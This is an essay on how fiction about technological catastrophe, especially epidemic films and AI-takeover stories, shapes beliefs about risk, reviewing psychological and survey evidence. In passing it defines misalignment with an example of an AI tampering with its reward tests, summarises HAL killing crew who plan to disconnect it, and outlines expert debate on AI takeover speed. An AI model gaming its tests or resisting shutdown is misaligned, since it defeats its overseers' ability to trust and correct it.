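# How fictional portrayals of technological catastrophe shape beliefs about AI risk

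## What catastrophe stories show and which beliefs they might change

Stories of technological catastrophe are novels, plays, films and television series in which a disease, a weapon or a machine causes harm on a very large scale. The 1995 film *Outbreak* is a good example. A smuggled monkey carries an African virus called Motaba into the United States, where the virus becomes airborne and people in a small Californian town fall ill. Motaba kills everyone it infects in under 48 hours. Sánchez-Angulo (2023), in *Microbial pathogens in the movies*, classes it as a typical "movie virus".

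Ebola, the real virus that Motaba most resembles, broke out that same year around Kikwit, in what is now the Democratic Republic of Congo. *Outbreaks of Ebola virus disease in Africa*, a survey of the recorded epidemics, lists 315 cases and 255 deaths there over 27 weeks. About four in five patients died, so the film exaggerated the deadliness only somewhat. It was less accurate about how fast the disease progresses and how it spreads. People incubate Ebola for 2 to 21 days, according to *Insights into the Early Epidemic Spread of Ebola in Sierra Leone*, and those who die do so 6 to 16 days after becoming infectious. In Kikwit the virus passed between patients in hospital, to people who nursed the sick, and to mourners at funerals.

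Far more people have watched a film like *Outbreak* than have read a table of Ebola epidemics, and they may carry the film's timings and causes into their beliefs about real diseases. The same may happen with artificial intelligence, where the films are at least as famous and there has been no real catastrophe to compare them with. Campaigners think it does. Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* quotes Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, who recalls that every early article about its work "had a Terminator in it". Her complaint is about journalists' choice of pictures and is little evidence of what readers believe. Much writing on this subject fails to distinguish between what a story shows, what people believe, and whether the story made them believe it.

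### Speed, growth and mechanism of harm

Below, "speed" means how quickly a danger goes from its first sign to large-scale harm. A pan of oil on a stove and a dripping pipe behind a wall can both ruin a house. The oil goes from smoke to flames in minutes, while the pipe may take years to rot the joists, which leaves time to repair it.

Films about disease tend to conflate how fast an illness kills a patient with how fast the epidemic spreads. A quicker death can slow the spread, since a virus that kills within two days has, other things equal, only two days to reach the next person. Real epidemics also spread at very different speeds. In May 2026 health authorities identified an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, one of the viruses that cause Ebola disease, in the Democratic Republic of Congo. It passed 1,000 confirmed cases within 40 days of the start of the response, compared with about 235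 days for the country's 2018 outbreak, according to US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention figures in Radio Generation's *DRC Ebola outbreak tops 11,000 cases, death toll hits 5,358* (2026). It would therefore be misleading to correct the film *Outbreak* by telling people that Ebola is slow.

Growth means the pattern by which a danger increases. Someone who puts £20 in a jar every week adds a fixed amount each time. An unpaid credit card debt at 2% a month is instead multiplied by a fixed factor, 1.02, each month, so it doubles about every 35 months.

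The 2026 epidemic went through something like both patterns. The country had 515 confirmed cases on 6 June, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus, Democratic Republic of the Congo* (2026). By 15 July WHO counted 2,124, a 4.1-fold increase in 39 days, or a doubling about every 19 days. Some of that early climb may be an artefact of testing, because the country went from two diagnostic laboratories to more than two dozen. At the same rate, the total would have reached about 120,000 by 3 November, but WHO counted 10,668. By mid-November the agencies running the response were reporting 400 to 500 new cases a week, according to allAfrica's *Six Months On, Accessing Hard-to-Reach Communities Key to Halting Ebola Outbreak* (2026). That is closer to growth by a fixed amount than by a fixed factor. A belief about how an epidemic grows can therefore be accurate at first and badly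 wrong five months later.

The mechanism of harm is the chain of causes by which a technology or disease hurts people. A family with a faulty gas boiler may fear an explosion when carbon monoxide is the likelier danger, and the two fears would lead them to buy different things. Stockwell (2026) explains in *What we know about the latest Ebola outbreak* that Ebola spreads through direct contact with the body fluids of a sick or dead person, or with things contaminated by those fluids. Gloves and careful burials prevent that contact. A viewer who took the airborne Motaba virus in the film *Outbreak* as a guide to Ebola would instead worry about sitting in a cinema, where the film sets a memorable scene of infection by coughing.

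### When a belief counts as distorted

A distortion is a gap, caused by exposure to a story, between a belief and the best available evidence. Many people who have never seen a film about Ebola are wrong about it, but their mistakes are ordinary errors, not distortions. A film can also change a belief without distorting it, by moving it towards the evidence.

Suppose researchers ask two groups how many days pass between an Ebola patient becoming infectious and dying, and only one group has just watched *Outbreak*. If the group without the film answers 12 days on average and the film group answers 2, the film has moved the average estimate outside the recorded range of 6 to 16 days. If the answers are 30 and 14, the film has also shortened the estimate, but made it more accurate. Researchers can therefore call a film's effect on a belief a distortion only after checking the belief against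 a benchmark.

For epidemics, the benchmark is the record of past outbreaks, which is good but covers a wide range of outcomes. Fatality rates in past Ebola outbreaks ran from 25% to 90%, according to WHO figures cited by Stockwell. The median outbreak lasted 118 days, according to *Delayed recognition of Ebola virus disease*. The West African epidemic began in December 2013, went unidentified until March 2014 and ended in June 2016, after more than 28,600 cases, according to *Epidemiology of Ebolaviruses from an Etiological Perspective*. *Managing emerging transnational public health security threats* reports that even within that epidemic, cases at the peak doubled every 15 to 20 days in Liberia and every 30 to 40 days in neighbouring Guinea and Sierra Leone. Many rough guesses fall within ranges like these, but a disease that kills every patient within two days falls outside them.

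Nobody has such a record for AI catastrophe, so the benchmark is expert judgement, and experts disagree. Two terms from their debate recur below. Misalignment is an AI system pursuing goals other than those its developers or users intended. A system that earns reward for passing tests and learns to tamper with the tests is misaligned, even if it has no malice. Takeoff is the period in which AI moves from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Researchers disagree about how long it would last, and therefore about how much time people would have to react.

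The accuracy of films about AI takeover is hard to judge because experts disagree about how a real attempt would unfold. Fictional takeovers usually involve a drawn-out war against machines with human-like motives. Some scholars expect that a real attempt would succeed or fail quickly, and that the harm would be a by-product of goals unrelated to hating people. If they are right, the films are too slow, the opposite of the error in *Outbreak*. Others consider a gradual process more likely, which would make the timing of the long war about right. For now, calling a person's belief about takeoff distorted only means that the person disagrees with some of the experts. Motive is slightly easier to judge, at least for existing systems. Javorsky maintains that they have "no malevolence, no human intent to them whatsoever", but she is a campaigner giving her judgement, and her remark does not settle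 what a future system might do.

Showing that the story caused the belief is no easier. In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 undergraduates in Budapest, 30 in 2021–22 and 30 in 2024–25, none studying science or engineering. They asked the students to imagine a very bad future with AI and robots, however unlikely, and asked separately what they expected to happen. One student answered the first question with only "Like the Matrix!" About a third of the sample used films as shorthand in this way, trusting the interviewer to fill in the rest, and mostly did not offer them as forecasts. A survey that recorded "the Matrix" as a belief in machine dictatorship would have misrepresented these students' views.

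Researchers disagree about how reassuring that is. Vicsek and Pinter describe one camp that holds that clichéd, hostile portrayals have a strong direct effect on public views. They contrast it with the sociologist Jenny Kitzinger, whose work on biotechnology in Britain found that most people did not treat science fiction films as a simple guide to what would happen. The Budapest students' responses fall between these two positions. They doubted the films' scenarios but thought that milder versions of the same problems could be real, so people may get ideas about what to worry about from a film even if they don't believe its story.

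### A short history of the two kinds of story

In the Czech writer Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which gave English the word "robot", artificial workers rebel and exterminate humanity. Later writers kept the rebellion but changed what the machine controls. In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), filmed in 1970, the American government gives a computer control of its nuclear arsenal, and the computer takes control of everyone. HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), controls a single spaceship and kills crew members when they plan to disconnect it. The military computer in *WarGames* (1983) controls nuclear missiles and cannot tell a game of nuclear war from a real one.

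In *The Terminator* (1984), a defence network starts a nuclear war and then hunts the survivors with humanoid machines. In *The Matrix* (1999), the machines have already won when the film opens, and they keep people docile in a simulated world. The villain of the most recent *Mission: Impossible* films, from 2023 and 2025, is the Entity, software with no robot body that moves through computer networks, forges what people see and hear, and tries to take control of the world's nuclear weapons.

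In four of these seven machine stories, the harm, actual or threatened, comes from nuclear weapons. Much of their speed is the speed of a missile exchange, which is little evidence of how fast an AI system would gain its abilities. The motives of HAL and the computer in *WarGames* come closest to what researchers mean by misalignment, since neither needs to hate anyone to cause harm. The list leaves out friendly machines, such as R2-D2 in *Star Wars*, but films about friendly machines can also portray a bad future. One of the Budapest students cited *WALL-E*, whose hero is a likeable robot, for its picture of people with nothing left to do.

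Epidemic films have a shorter history here and tend towards realism. *The Andromeda Strain*, Michael Crichton's 1969 novel, filmed in 1971, concerns a microbe from space that clots its victims' blood. The microbe is fanciful, but Sánchez-Angulo notes that the film's laboratory tests and equipment were state of the art for 1971. *Outbreak* replaced the patient laboratory work with helicopters and an army plot to bomb the infected town. Its heroes get antiserum for about 2,700 people from the blood of one small monkey, and Sánchez-Angulo leaves readers to work out whether that is possible.

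*Contagion* (2011) took the opposite approach to *Outbreak*. Its makers consulted working epidemiologists and based their virus on two real ones, Nipah and a pig virus. *Suspicious minds*, a study of distrust in epidemic films, describes a virus that kills about 25 to 30% of those it infects and a plot that runs over hundreds of days. *New ways*, an essay on pandemics in science fiction, points out that the virus spreads from an ordinary traveller along airline routes, and isn't released by a military experiment, a terrorist or a medical accident. The two films could therefore push a viewer's beliefs about speed and mechanism in opposite directions, so epidemic films may not have a single effect. Many people watched *Contagion* during the COVID-19 lockdowns, which gave researchers an unusual chance to study its effect on them.

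*Contagion* portrays its virus accurately but still follows a conventional plot. The literary scholar Priscilla Wald gave the name "outbreak narrative" to a formula in which disease travels from poor or marginal places to rich ones. Han and Curtis (2020), in *Social Responses to Epidemics Depicted by Cinema*, find that *Contagion* closely fits this formula. *COVID-19, Contagion, and Vaccine Optimism* identifies further stock elements in the film: a superspreader who plays the culprit, heroic doctors, and a vaccine that arrives almost as a saviour. Even a film that is accurate about details such as the incubation period can therefore influence whom its audience blames for an outbreak.

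### Four kinds of evidence

In content analysis, researchers study the stories themselves. They choose a set of films, decide what to look for, and record how often or in what form it appears. Han and Curtis did a loose version of this with epidemic films. They assembled a database from scholarly catalogues, Wikipedia and the Internet Movie Database, then picked films from it by hand, deliberately leaving out fantastical ones about apocalypse, bioterrorism and zombies. They conceded that a systematic sample was impractical. Their article can show that films often portray panic and that some instead portray resistance to heavy-handed officials, but it cannot show what share of all epidemic films do either. They did not question any viewers, so their claim that popular culture substantially influences how the public thinks diseases behave relies on other people's work.

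In a correlational survey, researchers ask people what they watch and what they believe, then check whether the two go together. Surveys can cover a whole country and a lifetime of viewing, which no laboratory experiment can. But if people who watch more robot films also fear AI more, the films may have frightened them, frightened people may seek out such films, or something else, such as age, may drive both. Statistical adjustment helps only with the alternatives that the researchers measured. Scientific American writes that entertainment "strongly shapes" perceptions of AI and cites a public opinion study from the University of Texas at Austin. That is a causal claim, and people's answers about their viewing and opinions cannot by themselves justify it.

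A randomised experiment can show whether a film changes beliefs. Researchers randomly assign participants to watch either *Outbreak* or something harmless, then ask everyone the same questions. With enough participants, the two groups will be alike on average in everything but the film, so a difference in their answers larger than chance would produce can be attributed to it. But the typical experiment tests one film or clip on volunteers who answer within the hour, and any change it finds may be gone in a week. Experiments also work less well for films that everybody already knows, such as *The Terminator*, because participants who don't watch the film in the study may have seen it or heard about it at any time in the past forty years.

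Most claims that a film changed policy, including the story of Ronald Reagan and *WarGames*, rest on testimony from an aide, a diary or the official that the official saw the film and was troubled by it. Good testimony, especially a note from the same week, can establish that the official saw the film and that it came up in a meeting. Occasionally it can show that the film prompted a particular question. It is harder to establish whether the official would have decided differently without the film, because the same person was also reading briefings, hearing from advisers and following the news. Memoirs add another problem, since anecdotes about a president and a film tend to be embellished in retelling.

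## How a made-up story changes a belief about the world

People who watch *Outbreak* know it is fiction, but knowing this does less than one might expect to keep the film from changing their beliefs. Psychologists and political scientists have proposed several ways this can happen. Repeated experiments support some of these explanations, while others have little more than a plausible argument behind them.

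### Picking up facts along the way

In the simplest case, a character says something about the real world, and the reader remembers it and later repeats it as fact. *Learning Facts From Fiction* (Marsh, Meade and Roediger, 2003) tested this in three experiments. Participants read short stories that contained both correct and incorrect information about the world, then took a general knowledge test. They were more likely to give an answer, right or wrong, if they had read it in a story. Reading the stories repeatedly strengthened the effect.

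The participants knew they were using the stories, but reading still made them more inclined to believe they had known the information before the experiment. This included errors that people who had not read the stories rarely produced. In one experiment in *Learning errors from fiction* (2006), warning readers in advance that fiction contains errors did not help.

Readers may fail to reject false statements because rejection takes effort. The psychologist Richard Gerrig argued that understanding a claim involves accepting it at first, and that disbelief is a second step that engrossed readers often skip. He and Deborah Prentice had people read a story about a student whose friends and parents stage his kidnapping. The characters mention real-world topics, and half of what they say about these topics is false, such as the claim that mental illness is contagious. *Persuasive Effects of Fictional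 Narratives Increase Over Time* (Appel and Richter, 2007) recounts that participants afterwards took longer to judge statements on topics the story had got wrong.

This route suits beliefs that can be stated in a sentence, such as how long a virus takes to kill or whether it travels through the air. A film can convey them very efficiently by having a scientist explain the disease to a general. But Marsh and colleagues used short written stories, and viewers may follow film dialogue more or less closely than readers follow a written story.

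### Absorption in the plot

A story can also change beliefs without any character stating them. Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, proposed that this happens through narrative transportation, or absorption in a story. An absorbed reader pictures the scenes, feels for the characters and stops attending to much else. That leaves less attention for counterarguments, so the reader moves towards believing what the events imply. A viewer caught up in the race to save the town in *Outbreak* is unlikely to question whether enough antiserum could be made in time.

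Green and Brock's best-known story, "Murder in the Mall", is about a psychiatric patient who kills a child. They wrote a questionnaire to measure absorption, with 11 general items, such as whether the reader felt mentally involved, and four about images from the particular story (OnFiction, 2014). In the first experiment, with 97 participants, people who scored higher held more beliefs consistent with the story and thought better of its protagonists. For "Murder in the Mall", such beliefs included a more negative view of psychiatric patients in general, although the plot concerned only one. The story need not be fiction to have this effect, as the University of Cambridge's *The Problem of Evidence (2)* points out.

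The link between absorption and beliefs is only correlational, so people who already feared psychiatric patients may have found the story more gripping. *Empowering Stories* addressed this problem by manipulating absorption experimentally, and found that absorption accounted for part of the story's effect. But it measured how much control readers felt they had over their own lives, which is very different from a belief about epidemics or machines.

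Transportation, or absorption in a story, may also matter less than its prominence suggests. *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* (Oschatz and Marker, 2020) pooled experiments that compared stories with non-story messages such as brochures. Stories were more persuasive overall by about 0.14 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average). Transportation accounted for only about 0.01 of that immediately after reading, and for no detectable part of it later. Few of the studies had measured transportation, so the estimate is rough, but it gives little support to the idea that absorption is the main reason stories persuade.

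### What comes easily to mind

A film can change how likely viewers think an event is without persuading them of anything. In 1973 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the availability heuristic, people's tendency to judge an event more likely when they can easily think of examples. Imagined examples appear to have the same effect. John Carroll reported in 1978 that people who had imagined Jimmy Carter winning the 1976 American presidential election thought his victory more likely than did people who had imagined Gerald Ford winning, although Carroll gave them no new information about either candidate. A film supplies the imagined events, so viewers don't have to come up with them themselves.

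Vivid cases can also outweigh statistics. Appel and Richter describe an experiment by Rhonda Gibson and Dolf Zillmann, who gave people either accurate figures about the consequences of carjackings or descriptions of particular incidents. The descriptions left people with a more distorted picture, and the distortion was larger a week later than right after reading. Vivid cases can overshadow an epidemic that doubles every three weeks in the same way, because for much of its course there is no scene to remember.

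Cultivation is a slower process. George Gerbner, an American communication researcher, argued that people who see the same kinds of images for years start to believe the real world is more like the one shown. On this theory, no single film matters much. Someone who has seen dozens of machine rebellions might come to think that machines normally rebel, without being able to trace the idea to any one film.

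The main support for Gerbner's theory is a large set of studies linking violent television to fear of becoming a victim of crime. Fictional stories were not the main focus of these studies. Appel and Richter read them as showing long-term effects, but the evidence is correlational. The theory has no founding experiment because researchers cannot randomly assign people to grow up watching television.

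### When people forget that it was fiction

Readers have a reason to discount an idea from a story they know is invented. If they later remember the idea but forget where it came from, they stop discounting it and their belief in it grows stronger. Psychologists call this a sleeper effect. General theories of persuasion predict instead that beliefs acquired from fiction will weaken, because readers do not think hard about passing remarks in a novel, and beliefs that people acquire without much thought tend to fade.

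Appel and Richter tested the two predictions on 81 people, most of them students in Cologne. They used a 19-page German version of the kidnapping story that contained eight true and eight false claims about the world. Fifty-eight participants read it and 23 read an unrelated story. About half answered questions on a nine-point scale immediately after reading, and the rest answered two weeks later. Compared with the unrelated story, the false claims moved beliefs away from the truth by 0.34 points immediately after reading and by 0.61 points after two weeks. True claims had no detectable effect, perhaps because most people already believed claims like "exercise strengthens your heart and lungs".

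This is the founding result for the idea that fiction gains influence over time, but it is less certain than it looks. The two figures come from different people, and each has a standard error of 0.13. The growth of 0.27 points is therefore about one and a half times its standard error, and chance could easily produce it. The statistically significant test was of the widening gap between true and false claims, and part of that widening came from a small, uncertain rise for true claims. Appel and Richter also assumed, without checking, that participants had forgotten the source. They suggested that a later experiment remind people of the story before asking for their beliefs. *Memory of fictional information* (2023) argues that keeping track of sources cannot by itself explain how people separate fiction from fact in memory.

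Later evidence mostly suggests that a story's persuasive effects fade. In *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment*, Rahmani, Montano and colleagues (2025) pooled randomised experiments on film, television and radio dramas. They report that effects declined in almost all the studies that measured them both early and late, although some remained after more than a year.

Adkins and Castle (2013), in *Moving Pictures?*, found this pattern with a Hollywood film. They told students the study was about the film rating system, then showed some of them *The Rainmaker*, in which an insurance company refuses to pay for a dying man's bone marrow transplant. Among those viewers, support for a new agency to oversee insurers rose by 0.43 points on a five-point scale. Two weeks later it was still 0.27 points above its starting level, while support among students who had watched a film about a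 rock band had barely changed. Opinions on government-run healthcare, the most heavily debated of the four policies in the survey, did not change significantly. Adkins and Castle had predicted this because they expected a film to influence people more on questions they had heard little about. The study measured opinions about policy, however, and beliefs about how a disease spreads may behave differently.

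*Learning From Fiction* (2009), which discusses nanotechnology and biotechnology, argues that people form opinions on such new technologies from experts who disagree, biased media coverage and stories. It suggests that the stories may affect which developments people expect and how they weigh risks against benefits.

The political scientists Daniel and Musgrave proposed in 2017 that fiction gives people "synthetic experiences", which the mind uses somewhat as it uses real ones. Someone who has watched a president handle a missile crisis in several films has, in a sense, experienced several such crises. Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young, writing for Good Authority, summarise the idea as fiction training people to think in slightly different ways. They add that researchers had hardly tested a further claim, that such ideas enable political action once politicians use them.

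Synthetic experience overlaps heavily with absorption and availability, and it is hard to say what it predicts that they don't. One possible difference is how people respond to a reminder that "this was only a film". If stories work like experience, much of the effect should survive the reminder. Appel and Richter's explanation, which depends on forgetting, implies that the reminder would remove the effect's growth over time.

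### How large the effects are

*Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives on beliefs, attitudes, intentions* (Braddock and Dillard, 2016) combined 37 results on beliefs, from 7,376 people. The average correlation between exposure to a story and beliefs consistent with it was 0.17. Exposure would therefore account for about 3% of the variation in people's beliefs (0.17² ≈ 0.029).

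The same figure looks more substantial when expressed as a difference between two groups of equal size, only one of which has encountered the story. Their average beliefs would differ by about a third of a standard deviation. If one person were chosen at random from each group, the person who had encountered the story would hold the belief closer to it about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the story had no effect. An effect of that size would be hard to notice in any one viewer, but it could matter in an audience of millions.

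Rahmani and colleagues found nearly the same effect for film, television and radio, which shifted beliefs by 0.32 standard deviations, with a plausible range from 0.08 to 0.55. Across all outcomes, the average effect was 0.32 in laboratories but 0.11 in field experiments, where conditions are closer to ordinary life, and the true field effect could be zero. Laboratory results therefore probably overstate the effect of seeing a film at the cinema.

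Some stories have no effect, which averages like these don't show. Nera, Pantazi and Klein (2018), in *These Are Just Stories, Mulder*, tested conspiracy-themed television fiction online and found that it did not persuade viewers. They suspected this was because the characters' arguments were too weak. Braddock and Dillard found signs that an unidentified factor makes some stories more persuasive than others. Their results were mixed on whether it matters that a story is fictional.

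None of this shows that stories change beliefs better than other messages do. Rahmani and colleagues looked at the few experiments that compared a drama with a non-story message carrying the same content, and found no significant difference. Oschatz and Marker found that stories had a greater effect on attitudes and intentions, but they detected no such advantage for beliefs, either immediately or later. A lecture on viruses may persuade as large a share of its audience as *Outbreak* does, but far more people will watch the film.

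### Whether a story is evidence

Stories change beliefs, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued that they mostly should not. According to LessWrong's *Generalization from fictional evidence*, he coined that phrase in a 2003 talk. He set out his argument in an essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). The fallacy is drawing conclusions about the real world from events that somebody made up to entertain.

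Yudkowsky thought that people treat the *Terminator* films as history from somewhere else, not as prophecy. Nobody hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of the films' nuclear war. But when someone mentions a very intelligent machine, people ask whether that led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, much as they might ask about a precedent from fourteenth-century Italy. This is the availability heuristic applied to events that never happened. His evidence comes from his own conversations, so it illustrates the error but doesn't show how common it is.

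Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes the complaint exact:

odds after seeing the film = odds before × (chance of the film if the danger is real ÷ chance of the film if it is not)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Suppose someone thinks there is a 5% chance, or odds of 1 to 19, that a certain kind of machine is dangerous. A studio then releases a film in which such a machine destroys a city. If the studio would have made the film whether or not the danger was real, because disaster films are popular, the likelihood ratio is 1. However frightening the film is, the person's belief should stay at 5%.

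Now suppose the studio took expert advice that made this plot twice as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 2, the odds become 2 to 19, and the belief should rise to 2/21, or about 9.5%. The viewer learns something from the film because what the experts knew affected the plot. Someone who had already heard those experts' views should not raise the estimate again after seeing the film.

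Repetition causes a similar problem. Film-makers copy one another, and nine imitations of a successful film provide almost no evidence about the world that the first did not. Ten films made independently, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, would raise a belief from 5% to about 98%. If cultivation works as Gerbner thought, it leads people to count the copies as if they were independent.

Fiction often contains true information. Readers studied by Marsh and colleagues learned both correct facts and errors from stories, and governments and charities commission dramas to teach people about HIV or vaccination. *Contagion*, which had expert advisers, is a fair guide to how a new virus could spread. Learning from these stories is consistent with Bayes' rule, because the truth influenced their content. But audiences often can't tell which parts it influenced. A story's persuasiveness doesn't help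 them tell, since Rahmani and colleagues found almost identical average effects for dramas designed to educate and dramas made mainly to entertain.

A story can reveal a possibility that its audience had not considered. Bayes' rule cannot update a person's belief in an idea to which they have never assigned a probability, because there are no prior odds to multiply. A viewer of *WarGames* may realise for the first time that a computer could start a war without wanting to hurt anyone. The film is hardly evidence that this will happen, but it gives the viewer a reason to look for evidence.

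Yudkowsky thought that most of the work in forecasting is choosing which possibilities deserve attention, and that storytellers do this badly because they have to entertain. He quoted the philosopher Nick Bostrom's point that films do not show humanity going extinct without warning, although this may be much more probable than heroes beating an army of robots. Yudkowsky also worried that borrowed scenarios stop people from thinking up their own. He is right that films supply a skewed list of possibilities, but some of them can still be worth checking, as long as nobody treats an idea's appearance in a film as a reason to think it probable.

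### Why detail convinces when it shouldn't

Adding a detail to a scenario can never make it more probable, because the detail has to come true along with everything else. Suppose, for illustration, that someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10%. If one happens, they think there is a 20% chance that it involves nuclear weapons, and if it does, a 10% chance that machines then hunt the survivors with humanoid robots. The full plot of *The Terminator* then has a probability of 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.2%.

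People often judge a detailed scenario to be more probable than a less detailed one that includes it, an error that Tversky and Kahneman named the conjunction fallacy. In 1982 they asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in the coming year. They asked another group to estimate the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would then break off relations. The second group gave higher estimates, even though a break in relations must be at least as probable as an invasion followed by a break.

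The invasion made the outcome feel more likely because it supplied a cause. In a plot, each event explains the next, and people mistake a smooth explanation for a probable one. Detail also makes a scenario easier to picture, and so easier to recall. Novelists cannot avoid such detail, as Yudkowsky shows with a parody in which the hero carries a titanium sword with 30% probability and an iron crowbar with 20%. A real story has to choose one weapon, and readers then remember the scenario as a single thing under a short name such as "the Matrix", which hides its separate assumptions.

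Detail can sometimes justify a higher estimate. A forecaster who had never thought about Poland might hear of a possible invasion and reasonably decide that a break in relations was more likely than they had thought. But they should then raise their estimate for the break itself, which would still be at least as likely as the break and the invasion together.

The same arithmetic applies to people who dismiss a danger because the film about it is silly. In the example above, proving that humanoid robots will never hunt anybody would lower the 10% risk only to 9.8%.

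## What viewers learned from epidemic films

Most epidemic films follow much the same plot, which Yamey and Hwang (2011) describe in *An outbreak of scientific accuracy*, a review in the British medical journal *BMJ*. A highly lethal microbe gets loose, people turn on each other, and a good-looking scientist finds a cure "at astonishing speed", often in somebody's blood. In *Infectious Diseases in Cinema*, Pappas, Seitaridis and colleagues (2003) had complained that films rarely portray infectious disease accurately. Apart from biographies of scientists and retellings of historical epidemics, the films they found were mostly about outbreaks of unknown agents.

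For *Cinematic Portrayal of Infectious Disease Outbreaks*, Dehority (2020) searched the Internet Movie Database and found 373 films about infectious disease, 142 of which feature a human outbreak or pandemic. He watched the 80 that had earned at least $10 million, won an Academy Award or still attracted references 25 years later. He left it to future research to determine whether the films affect compliance with medical advice.

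### Panic, experts, cures and transmission

Many of the films treat panic as inevitable. In *Panic in the Streets* (1950), officials in New Orleans keep a death from pneumonic plague out of the newspapers to prevent panic. In *The Killer That Stalked New York* (1950), the city panics when the smallpox vaccine runs out and officials try to hide the shortage. Han and Curtis argue that such scenes make exciting footage but hide the range of ways people really respond. They cite the influenza pandemic of 1918–20 as the leading modern example of people keeping up their social ties during mass death.

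Some films are closer to that record. In *The Painted Veil* (2006), set during a cholera epidemic in 1920s China, villagers carry on calmly until a foreign doctor starts moving their dead. Most of the unrest in *Contagion* comes from anger at the authorities and a shortage of reliable information. Viewers could therefore learn that crowds panic or that officials provoke them, depending on the film.

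Epidemic films differ in how they portray doctors and scientists. In eight of the nine earliest outbreak films that Dehority examined, made between 1914 and 1957, medical workers are selfless heroes. *Infectious Inequalities*, Han and Curtis's book based on a large database of films, finds that experts in later films are often partly heroes and partly resented outsiders. *Contagion* portrays them unusually favorably. The virologist Alice Huang told the *Los Angeles Times* that it was nice to see a film "where scientists aren't the evil ones".

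*Contagion* also depicts its cure more carefully. A review published by Alpha Omega Alpha (2021), an American medical honour society, praises it for showing scientists develop a vaccine step by step. But *COVID-19, Contagion, and Vaccine Optimism* points out that the film treats the vaccine as the end of the story and assumes that a frightened public will want it. Many people refused vaccination during the COVID-19 pandemic, so a film that shows vaccine development carefully can still mislead viewers about how the public will respond.

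Transmission is difficult to film because nobody can see a virus. A Japanese animation of 1926 gave the microbe a visible body. *Contagion* follows objects instead. OUPblog describes the chain from a credit card to a bartender's hand, the cash register and a glass on the bar. Some viruses survive on such surfaces for days, so this is a fair account of one route. But COVID-19 turned out to spread mainly through the air, which is much harder to follow with a camera than a glass is.

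Researchers have made several attempts to measure how a single film affects its viewers. This is a much smaller question than the one Han and Curtis raise. They doubt that anyone could measure precisely how much films and reality shape each other, and they may be right about cinema as a whole.

### What *Outbreak* did to viewers' sense of control

In an experiment published in 2001, the communication researcher C. M. Bahk showed the film *Outbreak* to an experimental group and measured participants' "health locus of control", meaning how far they believed a person's health depends on their own behaviour, on the doctors and others who provide care, and on chance. The film weakened viewers' belief in their own control over their health and strengthened their belief in the role of chance.

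Bahk was testing Bradley Greenberg's 1988 "drench hypothesis" that one striking portrayal can change beliefs more than many routine ones, whereas cultivation depends on years of repetition. Bahk therefore also measured how realistic viewers found the film, how much they identified with its characters and how involved they became. Beliefs about the power of doctors depended on how realistic the film seemed, and identification worked differently in men and women. These findings are weaker evidence of cause than the main effect, because viewers judged the film's realism for themselves. People who already trusted doctors may have found the heroic army doctors more believable.

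Bahk's main finding fits the plot of *Outbreak*, in which ordinary people can do almost nothing about the virus except wait for help. The experiment shows that a film about an invented virus can change a general attitude to health. It doesn't establish a distortion in the sense used here, because there is no correct figure for how much control people have over their health in general. Viewers who had overestimated their control might even have become more accurate.

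Beliefs with right and wrong answers are easier to assess. In May 2002 the Harvard School of Public Health (2002) surveyed viewers of the American hospital drama *ER* before and after an episode about smallpox. The share who knew that vaccination can protect someone who has been exposed to the virus but has no symptoms rose from 39% to 57%. The vaccine does offer protection if doctors give it within a few days of exposure, so viewers' beliefs became more accurate. The share who knew that patients with symptoms should be isolated rose from an already high 91% to 98%.

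The proportion of viewers who had talked about smallpox in the past week also rose from 6% to 20%, so some may have learned from those conversations rather than from the script. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the episode from the effect of anything else people heard about smallpox between the two surveys. To separate them, researchers need to compare viewers with similar people who didn't watch.

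### The *Contagion* survey

The most detailed study of an epidemic film's audience is *Going Viral*, a report by Blakley and Shin from the Norman Lear Center at the University of Southern California. They surveyed 1,007 people online between April and September 2014. *Contagion* had come out in 2011, so the survey could pick up lasting changes.

People choose what they watch, which means that viewers and non-viewers usually differ before the film begins. Blakley and Shin tried to correct for this with propensity score matching. A propensity score is the estimated probability that a person saw the film, given other things the researchers know about them:

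propensity score = P(saw *Contagion* | sex, film habits, worry about pandemics and so on)

Researchers estimate the score with logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. They then pair each viewer with a non-viewer who has a similar score, drop anyone left without a partner, and compare the two groups. Suppose a woman who watches many films about social issues has a score of 0.7 and saw *Contagion*. Her partner also has a score of 0.7 but did not see it. The two may differ in many ways, but over many pairs the characteristics used to estimate the score should balance out, though unmeasured ones may not.

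Of the people who answered, 342 had seen the film and 329 had not. Only 489 answered every question needed for the score, and matching reduced these to 163 pairs.

Viewers did better than their partners on a quiz about viral pandemics, and more of them knew that viruses mutate. They were more likely to report preparing an emergency kit, talking to friends, family and neighbours about viruses, and washing their hands frequently. They were no more likely to cover their faces when coughing, stay home when ill or avoid touching their faces. The two groups were equally familiar with the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and had similar opinions of it.

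The hand-washing result fits the film's depiction of a virus spreading through contaminated objects. But the lack of a difference in face-touching doesn't, because a virus on someone's fingers still has to reach their eyes, nose or mouth. The answers about behaviour may also partly reflect intentions, since the survey asked people how likely they were to take the actions the film recommends.

The share of the sample getting a flu shot for the first time rose from 7% in 2011 to 31% in 2013, and the increase was the same among people who had seen *Contagion* and people who had not. Researchers who surveyed only viewers might have attributed the increase to the film.

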